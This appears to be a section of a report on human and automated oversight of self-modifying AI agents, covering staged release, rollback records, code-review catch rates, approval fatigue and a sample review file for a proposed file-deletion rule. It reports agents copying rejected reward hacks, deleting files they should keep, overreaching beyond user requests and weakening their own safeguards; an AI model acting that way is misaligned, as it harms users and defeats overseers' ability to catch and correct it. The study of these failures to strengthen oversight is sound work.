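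A rejected change can still influence an agent that can read it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labeled it rejected. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% still cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none. Vaid studied agents copying one another, and nobody has tested whether an agent also copies its own rejected proposals. Until somebody does, it seems safer to let reviewers read rejected changes but hide them from the agent.

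### Releasing changes in stages

A bad change spreads less if the agent cannot learn from it until it has passed checks. Shang and colleagues tested a staged release with three levels. A new skill starts as Cold, meaning the system stores it but does not show it to the agent. It becomes Warm if it has the right format, does not lower the success rate on 14 held-out tasks and passes a review by a language model. It becomes Hot, and enters the agent's instructions, only if adding it to the other Hot skills raises their joint score.

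With this system, the success rate rose in every round and reached 72%, with 37 skills instead of 179. Without the joint test, the agent ended with 58 skills and a success rate of 64%, which suggests that some skills were harmful only in combination. The 72% is optimistic because the agent was tested on the same 50 tasks it had learned from. On 25 tasks not used in the process, the rate was 44%, compared with 32% for an agent with three basic handwritten skills.

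After testing, an operator can try an approved change on a small share of real tasks before putting it into full use. This trial protects later changes only if the agent writes them without access to the change on trial or to notes from tasks that used it.

### What a rollback needs to have on record

A rollback returns the agent to an earlier version. The operator has to keep records from the start to be able to roll back without losing months of good changes.

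| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A full copy of the harness before each change, with any model weights the operator holds | Restoring an earlier version |
| The skills, notes and instructions in front of the agent when it wrote each change | Finding later changes that may have inherited a fault |
| The version of the agent that did each task, and its actions outside the system | Finding work that someone has to correct |
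| The exact model and the tests used at each approval | Knowing which results still apply |

The second record is the one most likely to be missing. According to Shang and colleagues, existing skill libraries do not store it.

Suppose an operator has approved 60 changes and discovers that number 40 was harmful. Deleting only number 40 may leave later changes that it influenced. Restoring version 39 is safe but loses the 20 later changes. If the operator can tell from the records that the agent could see number 40 when it wrote eight of those 20, the operator can restore version 39, add the other 12 back and send the eight for new review. The 12 still need testing together, because some may have worked only alongside a change that has been removed.

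This approach saves little if the agent reads all its skills every time it writes a new one, because every later change could then descend from the harmful one. Giving the agent only the skills relevant to the job makes its tasks take less compute and makes a later rollback more selective.

A rollback does not take back what the agent has already sent out, such as two weeks of wrong refunds, but the operator can use the list of affected tasks to see whom to contact.

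### Testing again when the model changes

Every test result comes from a harness working with a particular model, and it may carry over only slightly to another model, even when all the safeguards are still in place. In the operations tasks in *Masked Erosion*, with three steps per task and all four safeguards, DeepSeek completed 30% of the ordinary tasks and never deleted anything it should have kept in the trap tasks. With the same harness, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 100% of the ordinary tasks but deleted something it should have kept in 70% of the trap tasks. A test gate that scored only completed tasks would have strongly favored switching from DeepSeek to Haiku.

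A new model therefore needs the full set of safety tests before it goes into service, including the tests with each safeguard removed, because the margin may be different. This applies even to a cheaper model that handles only the easy requests, or an update from the model's supplier. An operator who rents a model should lock it to an exact version where the supplier allows it. Otherwise the agent can change without any proposal reaching the approval gate.

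## How many defects people find when they review code

After a change passes its tests, somebody has to read it and decide whether to approve it. This task is similar to code review, which researchers have studied for fifty years. In the studies below, reviewers found between 3% and 82% of the faults. Reviewers had different amounts of time, preparation and guidance, and the researchers did not all count the same thing.

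### From 3% to 82%

The highest figure is for formal inspection, in which several people with fixed roles study the code, discuss it in a meeting and record the errors by type. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) introduced the method. According to *Inspect Code* (Yoakum, 2019), a post on a programmer's blog, inspections can account for up to 82% of all errors found and take up about 15% of development resources.

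That figure is a share of only the errors that somebody found. If inspection finds 82 errors, later testing finds 18 and another 50 go unnoticed, inspection has caught 82 out of 150, or 55%. The figure is also a best case. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) cites a lower estimate, that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects.

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) gave 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students small programs to check. The four programs contained 34 known faults. Each person used three methods: reading the code, testing the program against its specification, and writing tests that ran every statement. When reading the code, they had to work out what each part did, combine the parts into an account of the whole program, and compare that account with the specification.

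The professionals found more faults by reading than by either kind of testing, and found them faster. In one group of students, reading did no better than testing against the specification, and in the other all three methods did equally well. Reading was best for finding faults in how parts of a program fit together, and testing against the specification was best for finding faults in the order of steps. Readers also estimated most accurately what share of the faults they had found.

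Security flaws seem to be harder to find. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a doctoral thesis from Berkeley, includes an experiment in which 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known flaws. None found all seven. Their results were poor overall and varied widely, and neither experience nor education predicted who would do well. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of the reviewers who seemed better may just have been more suspicious. An operator who chose approvers only by how many flaws they find might get people who reject a lot of good changes.

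### Telling reviewers what to look for

The 3% comes from *Less is More* (2022), by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues. They asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review the same 160-line change, which let users register for a web service. The researchers had planted two security flaws in it. The code wrote users' private login data to a log file whenever the database reported an error, and it protected passwords with MD5, which attackers have long been able to break.

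Some reviewers received no special instructions. The others learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and some of these also had to work through one of two checklists. The long checklist had 22 items, some irrelevant to the change, and the short one had seven, all relevant. Both included items that pointed to the planted flaws.

| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the data leak | Found the weak password protection |
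|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Instruction to look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and long checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and short checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues say that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. Across both flaws, reviewers without the instruction found 12% and the other three groups together found 54%, or 4.5 times the rate. The 3% is one reviewer out of 33, so the true rate could be as high as 16%. The effect is still very large for one sentence of guidance.

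The reviewers' explanations partly explain this. Most of those who missed the leak without the instruction said they had been thinking about something else, such as the structure of the code, or had overlooked the line. Three of those who missed the password flaw said that finding it was not their job. Reviewers who had the instruction and still missed the password flaw usually said they did not know MD5 was unsafe.

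Neither checklist made a statistically significant difference. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of seven percentage points. It also did not test a checklist without the instruction, so checklists might still help reviewers who have had no other guidance.

Other research also supports telling reviewers what to look for. In experiments by Porter and Votta, described in an article in Communications of the ACM, reviewers who each looked for particular classes of error found more errors than reviewers in standard Fagan inspections. In another study described in the article, customers encountered 90% fewer errors when inspectors had been trained in how to read code instead of how to run an inspection.

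Adding a second reviewer also helps, though less than a good instruction. If an operator picked two people at random from the group that had only the instruction, there would be a 71% chance that at least one would find the leak. Without the instruction, the chance would be 6%, and it would take about twenty people to match one reviewer who had the instruction. Two colleagues with the same training are likely to miss the same things, so a second reviewer adds less in practice than this calculation suggests.

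### How much code, how fast and for how long

The most widely repeated limits on code review come from a study at Cisco by Smart Bear, which sells review software. For ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers reviewed every change to Cisco's conferencing software before it entered the shared code. An article on CMCrossroads draws three limits from 2,500 of these reviews. A reviewer should review no more than 200 lines at once, or 400 at most, go no faster than 400–500 lines an hour, and stop after about an hour. Conley, a blogger who read the study, reports that reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

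Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the study measured defects found per line, not the share of defects found. The article also gives a typical rate of about 15 defects an hour. A reviewer who finds defects at that rate will record 100 per 1,000 lines when reading 150 lines an hour, but only 10 when reading 1,500. The faster reviewer may have missed many defects, or may have been reading a large, routine change that contained few. The developers chose their own pace, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

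The one-hour limit rests partly on the other two limits, 400 lines at once and 400 lines an hour, because a reviewer reading at the maximum speed reaches 400 lines in an hour. The article adds that concentration drops after 60–90 minutes in other kinds of demanding work.

Later evidence has a similar weakness. Duerschmid's *Modern Code Review* cites a study of 212,687 pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before someone merges them into the shared code. Of the defects that reviewers detected, 66–75% were in changes of 200–400 lines. That may be because people review changes of this size well, or because these changes contain most of the defects.

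The limits are still sensible as upper bounds, because a person who approves 2,000 changed lines in ten minutes has not read them. But reading a short change slowly does not guarantee a high catch rate. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, the change was only 160 lines long, and 32 of the 33 reviewers who were not given the instruction missed the leak.

Reviewers seem to find most defects while preparing for a review meeting, not during it. IfSQ's *Code Inspection Boosts Productivity* cites a study of 13 reviews at AT&T in which people found 90% of the defects while preparing and only about 10% in the meeting. If that holds more widely, an approval board whose members first see a change in the meeting would miss most of the defects they could have found.

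In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, authors added notes explaining their changes, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. The authors might have noticed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have led reviewers to check only what they mentioned. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the code. But an agent can write a fluent explanation without rechecking anything, so an operator can't assume that a well-explained self-modification with few objections has few faults.

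### What reviewers comment on

Most of what reviewers find does not affect whether the software works. Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects found in nine industry reviews and 23 student reviews. About 75% made the code harder to understand or change, without affecting anything a user would see. Mäntylä and Lassenius also cite an earlier study of 130 inspection sessions, by Siy and Votta, in which 60% of the issues raised were of this kind, 22% were false alarms and 18% were faults that would make the software fail.

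These figures are shares of what reviewers found, so they do not show what proportion of serious faults reviewers catch. Reviewers may find few serious faults because testing has already removed most of them. But the figures do show that the number of comments is a poor measure of protection. At Siy and Votta's rates, only about two in ten comments concern a real failure. A person may suggest ten improvements to the wording of an agent's instructions and not notice that the agent no longer has to ask before spending money.

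Comments on clarity are useful in themselves. In one experiment that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, programmers took 36% longer to fix errors in a badly structured program than in a well-structured one that did the same thing. A self-modifying agent builds on its earlier changes, so confusing text makes later reviews harder. It still makes sense for an approval gate to count these comments separately from objections that a change is harmful.

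### What people catch that tests miss

Experienced reviewers reject many changes that have passed every test. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the open-source projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They reviewed 265 repairs by AI agents that had passed the benchmark's tests, along with 47 repairs that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know which were which.

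Maintainers turned down 32% of the human-written repairs. METR used this rate as a baseline for how much maintainers' decisions vary, and concluded that even after adjusting for it, maintainers would not merge about half of the agents' repairs. Some of the rejected agent repairs did not fix the problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were too long or did not follow the project's conventions.

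An approval gate can therefore stop faults that a test gate lets through. The size of the effect is less certain, because the agents had only one attempt and could not respond to comments, which a human developer would normally do. The maintainers also could not run the usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

The 32% also suggests that false rejections can be a problem. If 100 of 1,000 changes are harmful and a reviewer catches 46% of them, the rate at which the instructed reviewers caught the data leak, 54 harmful changes are approved. These make up 5.7% of approved changes if the reviewer rejects no good ones. If the reviewer also rejects 32% of the good changes, they make up 8.1%, not far below the 10% before review, and the reviewer has blocked 288 good changes to stop 46 harmful ones. This is only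 an illustration, because the two rates come from different studies.

On average, however, the maintainers judged the human repairs to be 90% of the way to something they would merge, and in many rejections they wanted only a small correction. An agent can make such corrections quickly, so a false rejection does less harm if the gate lets the agent revise and resubmit its proposal, though the reviewer then has to read the change twice.

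### How often anyone reviews agents' code

Outside experiments, many agent-written changes have no visible human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews only from other agents, and a person had visibly taken part in the remaining 15.9%. Not all of the pull requests were merged.

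Duma and colleagues could not tell whether a maintainer who merged a change without writing anything had read it carefully or not at all, so some changes with no recorded review may have been reviewed. They also counted short remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review, so some of the 15.9% may have had no more than a glance.

The comparison with human authors is also less alarming than the headline figures. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in 30.1% of those by agents and 30.8% of those by humans. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were commands to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on changes by people. Such commands show that somebody was present, but they are not judgments on the change.

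*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) studied 9,427 closed pull requests by agents, using data up to August 2025. Of the 6,819 that developers accepted, 1,501 (22%) had review comments. On average, developers accepted 74.1% without modifying them. Developers who contributed less to a project, and so probably knew its code less well, were more likely to merge an agent's change without running any automatic checks.

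Practice may have changed since then. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 50% of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen to around 14%, about the same as for changes by people. By contrast, another study the paper mentions found that individual reviewers became less critical over time.

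Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The corresponding figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's changes if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

The person who runs an agent knows what it is for, which helps them judge a change it proposes to itself. But they also want the agent to work better and may have asked for the improvement. An operator who reports what share of changes a person approved should also report how often the approver was the person who wanted the change.

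### How reviewers decide whom to trust

Reviewers usually know something about the author of a change, such as whether that person's earlier work was good, but they have less of this information about an agent. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how they review changes by people and by AI. About 65% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less. Instead of the author's record, they considered the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI and whether the change was limited in size.

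In the survey, 55.2% of respondents said that reasoning through critical cases themselves was enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. They also said they relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes. If some doubt remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% a human-written one. Another paper on the survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that respondents were more willing to spend time on a change if somebody could explain it, answer questions and take responsibility for it after the merge.

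These are people's accounts of what they do, and experiments give more mixed results. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), the 28 participants were better at checking and repairing code when they knew that an AI had written it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read human-written code with planted faults, some of it falsely labeled as the work of an AI tool. Reviewers spent more time on the code with that label but gave it the same scrutiny. In the largest experiment, by Singh and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision. Rahman and colleagues report that labeling an AI as the author made no clear difference, but that developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

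Labeling a proposal as an agent's work is therefore unlikely to help much by itself, and an approver of self-modifications already knows who the author is. There is better evidence for keeping changes simple and for naming a person accountable for each one. The agent can answer questions about its proposal, but it can't take responsibility for the result.

### Reading a 40-line rewrite of instructions

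None of these studies had people approve changes that an agent had made to itself. The results can be applied with some confidence to changes in tools and harness code, which are similar to ordinary code, but with less confidence to changes in instructions, which are less similar.

The time a reviewer needs to check a change to an agent's instructions depends more on how many kinds of task the text governs than on how long it is. Suppose a customer service agent proposes to rewrite 40 lines of its instructions. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would finish in six minutes, but that rate is for code, where the programming language determines what each line does. The effect of an instruction depends on how the model responds to it, and a single instruction can affect every conversation the agent has.

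Prose instructions also have no compiler to reject a badly formed sentence, and often no line is plainly wrong. For example, a change might replace "Check that the name on the order matches the customer before issuing a refund" with "Confirm the order details and issue refunds promptly." Both are reasonable English, and the second is shorter and friendlier. But it omits the name check, so an agent that follows it may give refunds to people who ask about somebody else's order.

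A fault like this resembles the data leak more than the weak password protection. A reviewer who has heard of MD5 can recognize the danger from the name alone, but finding the leak required thinking through what would happen when the database failed. To find the refund fault, a reviewer must likewise imagine a dishonest customer, and also notice that a check has been removed. When an agent rewrites a whole passage, software that marks differences may mark all 40 lines as changed, which makes one missing check hard to see.

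The experiment by Braz and colleagues suggests asking the approver about a particular harm. An approver is more likely to find the fault when asked "Could anyone now get a refund for an order that isn't theirs?" than when asked "Is this change acceptable?" Even the general instruction to look for security problems had a large effect, so the question doesn't have to anticipate the exact fault, but whoever writes it has to know what the agent could damage.

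Reviewers can also adapt the reading method that Basili and Selby used. Before reading the agent's explanation, the reviewer writes down what the agent would do under the old and new text in a few situations, such as an angry customer, a missing order number or a request about another person's account. Any difference that the proposal does not mention is a reason to ask questions. The reviewer can then run the agent in those situations to check the predictions, since nobody can confirm them from the text alone.

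Until operators have measured their own reviewers, they can reasonably hope that an attentive person who knows what kind of harm to look for will catch about half of the defects. Someone asked only whether a change looks good could miss nearly all faults like the refund rule. Even these estimates may be too high, because the reviewers in that experiment had only one change to read, while an approver may have dozens in a day.

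## How repeated approval requests wear down attention

A coding agent may ask its user for permission dozens of times in a session, and nearly all of the requests are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review these requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a single permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command.

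Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but it accounts for only a small part of the misses, because testers who stayed as alert as they were at the start would still have missed about 83% of the commands.

Anthropic also tested the commands on auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%) and did equally well in long and short sessions.

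### How far the 13.6% applies

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so some may have approved the destructive command because it could not harm their own projects. Knowing they were being evaluated could also have made testers more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study cannot show whether a few careful people would catch nearly all such commands or everyone would catch a small share. Anthropic also does not explain how the timing of the planted command was chosen. If the people who clicked fastest also got through the most prompts, part of the fall from 17% to 5% may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

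Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected harmless prompts, but its users reject about 3% of prompts in ordinary work. If the testers rejected 3% of the harmless ones, their review was better overall than approving everything, but hardly better after 50 prompts. For example, if 10% of all prompts were harmful, 9.0% of those the testers approved would be harmful on average, and 9.8% after 50 prompts.

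Anthropic published these figures while arguing for a product, in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests do not produce safe behavior. But he points out that the classifier would have let 11% of the commands through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

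Approving a command is also different from approving a self-modification. A permission prompt interrupts someone doing another job, whereas reviewing a proposed change is a job in itself, which should make it easier to pay attention. But a rewritten refund instruction that omits a name check is less obviously dangerous than the planted commands were. The number of requests could be similar. In the Self-Healing Harness experiments, an average of 78 rules per run passed the automatic gate, so a person who had to approve them all would go well past the fiftieth request.

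An independent experiment found a much higher catch rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They faced only 18 requests, and each one described the action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. Their answers depended heavily on the action. While 88% let the assistant phone the airport, only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was traveling. A reviewer's catch rate for one kind of harm may therefore be a poor predictor of their catch rate for another.

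### Why people approve prompts but reject plans

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. They may pay more attention to larger decisions, or plans may give them more to object to. Most commands are harmless, so approving 97% of them could be correct. A plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted, and rejecting it may just be a way to ask for another draft.

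The two explanations lead to different advice on self-modifications. If larger decisions get more attention, an operator could combine ten small edits to an agent's instructions into one weekly proposal and expect the reviewer to catch more. If plans only contain more to object to, the combined proposal would be rejected more often, mostly over wording or priorities, but the reviewer would be no more likely to notice the one harmful edit, and the nine harmless ones might even hide it. Rejection rates cannot show which explanation is right. That would require planting the same harmful step in plans and in single prompts and comparing how often reviewers catch it, and Anthropic planted it only in prompts.

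Many users get rid of the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. (A few reports involved both.)

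Someone who is tired of reviewing an agent's requests to change its memory notes may exempt all memory notes from review. That exemption changes the agent's permissions, so a second person should have to agree to it.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% included a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison was observational, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work people do in each mode.

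### Time spent watching

Psychologists have studied lapses of attention since the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines 30 to 45 minutes into a shift. Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, a decline called the vigilance decrement. This finding led to a recommendation to limit such shifts to 30 minutes.

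Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, dispute that repetition wears down experts' attention in their normal work. They analyzed how 360 specialists read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The specialists' cancer detection rate did not fall over sessions of 200 women's mammograms, which most specialists took over two hours to read. They also raised fewer false alarms as a session went on, calling back 4.66% of women for further tests at the start and 3.24% by the 200th woman. An earlier Norwegian study had found a slight decline, with about 5% fewer cancers detected over the first 100 cases, but it could not rule out that the cases differed.

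Someone who reviews self-modifications can set their own pace and take breaks, as the mammography specialists could and Mackworth's observers could not. Anthropic's testers could presumably slow down too, yet they did much worse after 50 prompts. One likely reason is that they were there to write code, whereas the specialists' task was to find cancers. An approver who also has to get the agent's work finished is more like the testers.

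### When harmful changes are rare

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rarely there. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people looked for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among other objects and let half of them correct their previous answer.

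| Images that contained a tool | Missed, no corrections | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Among people who could correct themselves, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. But each group had only ten people, and later researchers have found the effect hard to remove. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not clearly change. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average effect may be smaller.

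Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers when cancer was as rare as in normal practice, and 12% of the same cancers when it was common. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect, even in novices, possibly because the task was easy.

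All of these people were searching images, and reading a proposed change is slower, so the effect on an approval gate could be smaller. If the effect does carry over, better tests will make the reviewer catch a smaller share of the harmful changes that reach them. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented changes, reviewer A lets 40 of the 100 harmful ones through. If the operator adds tests that stop 90 of those 100, only about 1% of the reviewer's queue will be harmful. The reviewer would let four harmful changes through at the original 60% catch rate, but seven if rarity halved that rate to 30%. The tests would still be well worth having, but an operator who measured the reviewer before adding them would overestimate how well the two work together.

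### Requests that look alike

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their own phones. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for certain risky permissions, such as deleting their photos. Participants followed this rule much less by the end. The decline was considerably smaller among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

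Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?*, had people dismiss the same pop-up repeatedly, then tested whether they noticed when its text changed. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, objected that participants had almost nothing to lose by missing the change. In an extended version, participants earned a little money each time they clicked through a harmless warning, but lost all of it if they clicked through a real one. Habituation still occurred, but the risk of losing money made people more careful.

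The same objection applies to Anthropic's experiment, so people whose own files are at risk might catch more than 13.6%. It also applies to an approver who never learns what an approved change did.

Proposed changes to an agent differ in content, but they may all arrive on the same form with "all tests passed" at the top. Changing the form's color now and then would follow the approach of the phone experiment, but it would probably help more to start the form with whatever is unusual about the change, such as a new permission or a deleted rule.

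### Relying on an earlier check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's judgment without checking it enough. A reviewer who knows that a change has passed its tests may assume that someone or something has already checked it for harm.

One group in Yan's experiment was in a similar position. A model allowed eight of the 18 actions by itself and sent participants the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants had fewer requests to read, and most deserved a refusal. They approved those seven actions 46% of the time, compared with 40% among people who decided on all 18, so the filter did not make people noticeably better at refusing what it sent them. The difference is small enough to be chance, and Yan did not set out to test automation bias.

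### Sending people fewer requests

The most common advice against approval fatigue is to limit requests to the riskiest changes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one. A coding agent proposed 125 actions. Under the best policy, the reviewer checked 64% of them, and 42% of the dangerous actions got through. When the reviewer checked all 125, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed decline in reliability, and the simulation did not involve real people.

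Anthropic's testers were far from perfect even at the start, which weakens the case for sending reviewers fewer requests. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of the harmful changes among the first 50 requests and 5% among the next 50. If harmful changes are spread evenly, reviewing all 100 requests catches 11% of them. Reviewing just the 50 riskiest catches more only if those 50 include at least 65% of the harmful changes. This calculation leaves out the extra time the reviewer would have for each request, which could matter more than the number of requests.

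Yan's third group tested another way to reduce requests. These 35 participants first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. Requests fell from 18 to an average of 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The practical lesson for operators is to decide in advance which changes an agent may never make, because "ask" only postpones the decision.

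### Limits, rotation and forced reasons

Cervical screening limits people to 10 to 15 minutes of searching without a break, and airport baggage screening limits them to 20 to 30 minutes. In one study, baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and take breaks when they chose detected as many simulated threats as colleagues who worked for 20 minutes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue against fixed limits for breast screening because accuracy improved during long sessions. A cap of 50 approval requests per session would fit Anthropic's figures, but Anthropic did not test whether stopping there, or taking a break, restores the early catch rate. The cap is therefore a reasonable guess, as are limits on the length of a code review.

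*Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* describes the closest test of rotation. Two specialists read the same mammograms in different orders, so that if both became less attentive toward the end of a batch, they would not miss cancers in the same women. This made no difference in short sessions. Rotating approvers from week to week is a different measure, and the trial does not show whether it works. Weekly rotation also means each new approver knows less about the agent's earlier changes.

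Another common recommendation is to require a written reason for every approval. Busse and colleagues describe tests of two related measures, neither of which required a reason. In one, people had to type out the message in a pop-up before they could continue. They noticed changes in the text far more often, even after many repetitions, but took much longer to respond. In the other, people who knew that somebody might read their answers to email warnings did not become habituated, but checking the answers took a lot of work. An approver can write "tests pass, improves accuracy" without opening the change, so it would be better to require a fact that only someone who had read the change could supply, such as which tasks the agent will now handle differently. This should apply to approvals as well as rejections, because approving becomes the easier choice if only rejections require an explanation.

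A simpler idea is to disable the approve button for ten seconds. Studies of how people search for rare targets disagree on whether a forced delay helps. Letting the reviewer take back an approval before the change goes live is easy, but it mainly catches hasty slips. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that such slips explain many errors in radiology, where a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

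The best-supported way to help people find rare targets is to add known targets and tell people afterward whether they found them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven measures and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, though they also increased false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, instead scattered the known targets through the task, which worked equally well without increasing false alarms.

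For an approval gate, the equivalent would be planted changes, which could keep reviewers alert and measure their catch rate. But when Becker and colleagues had people search for two different letters, the known targets mainly helped them find the letter that appeared more often among those targets. Planted changes that all remove a refund check might therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a new permission.

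## Preparing the evidence for the reviewer and adding an AI reviewer

A reviewer needs the facts that would reveal the harm they are looking for, and the operator's software can collect most of them before the review starts. For a self-modification, the reviewer should receive the exact changes, the failure that prompted them, the results on protected cases, what the agent did on the same tasks before and after the modification, the safeguards affected, and how to undo it.

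### A file for one proposed change

Suppose an agent looks after the shared disks at a research company. One of its rules is "Ask the owner before deleting any file you did not create." The agent proposes adding "except for temporary files" to the end.

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Exact difference | Four words added to the rule about asking the owner |
| Failure that prompted it | A nightly job stopped because the disk was full. The agent had found 40 GB of temporary files, but their owner took nine hours to answer. |
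| Protected cases | The agent still does all 40 correctly. |
| Behavior on the same tasks | The software replayed 12 past cleanups on a copy of the disk. In one, the new version deleted 14 files from a folder called "tmp_results". The old version had asked first, and the owner had said no. |
| Safeguards affected | This rule is the only safeguard against deleting other people's files. |
| How to undo it | Restore the old rule. Backups skip temporary folders, so files deleted in the meantime are lost. |

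Comparing the two versions' behavior reveals the problem. The new wording looks reasonable, since most temporary files are worthless, and none of the protected cases has anyone's work in a temporary folder. Comparing scores would not have helped, because the task was to free up space and deleting the 14 files did that. The reviewer's file therefore has to list what each version did, but it can leave out the actions both versions took.

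The last two rows show that the fault is serious, because no other safeguard would have saved the files and restoring the rule would not bring them back. The reviewer could reject the change and suggest that the agent move temporary files to a spare disk for 30 days before deleting them. That would fix the original failure and give owners time to object.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a file like this helps reviewers catch more bad changes. The file's usefulness also depends on which tasks the operator replays, and with 12 other cleanups the comparison might have shown nothing wrong.

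### The agent's own summary

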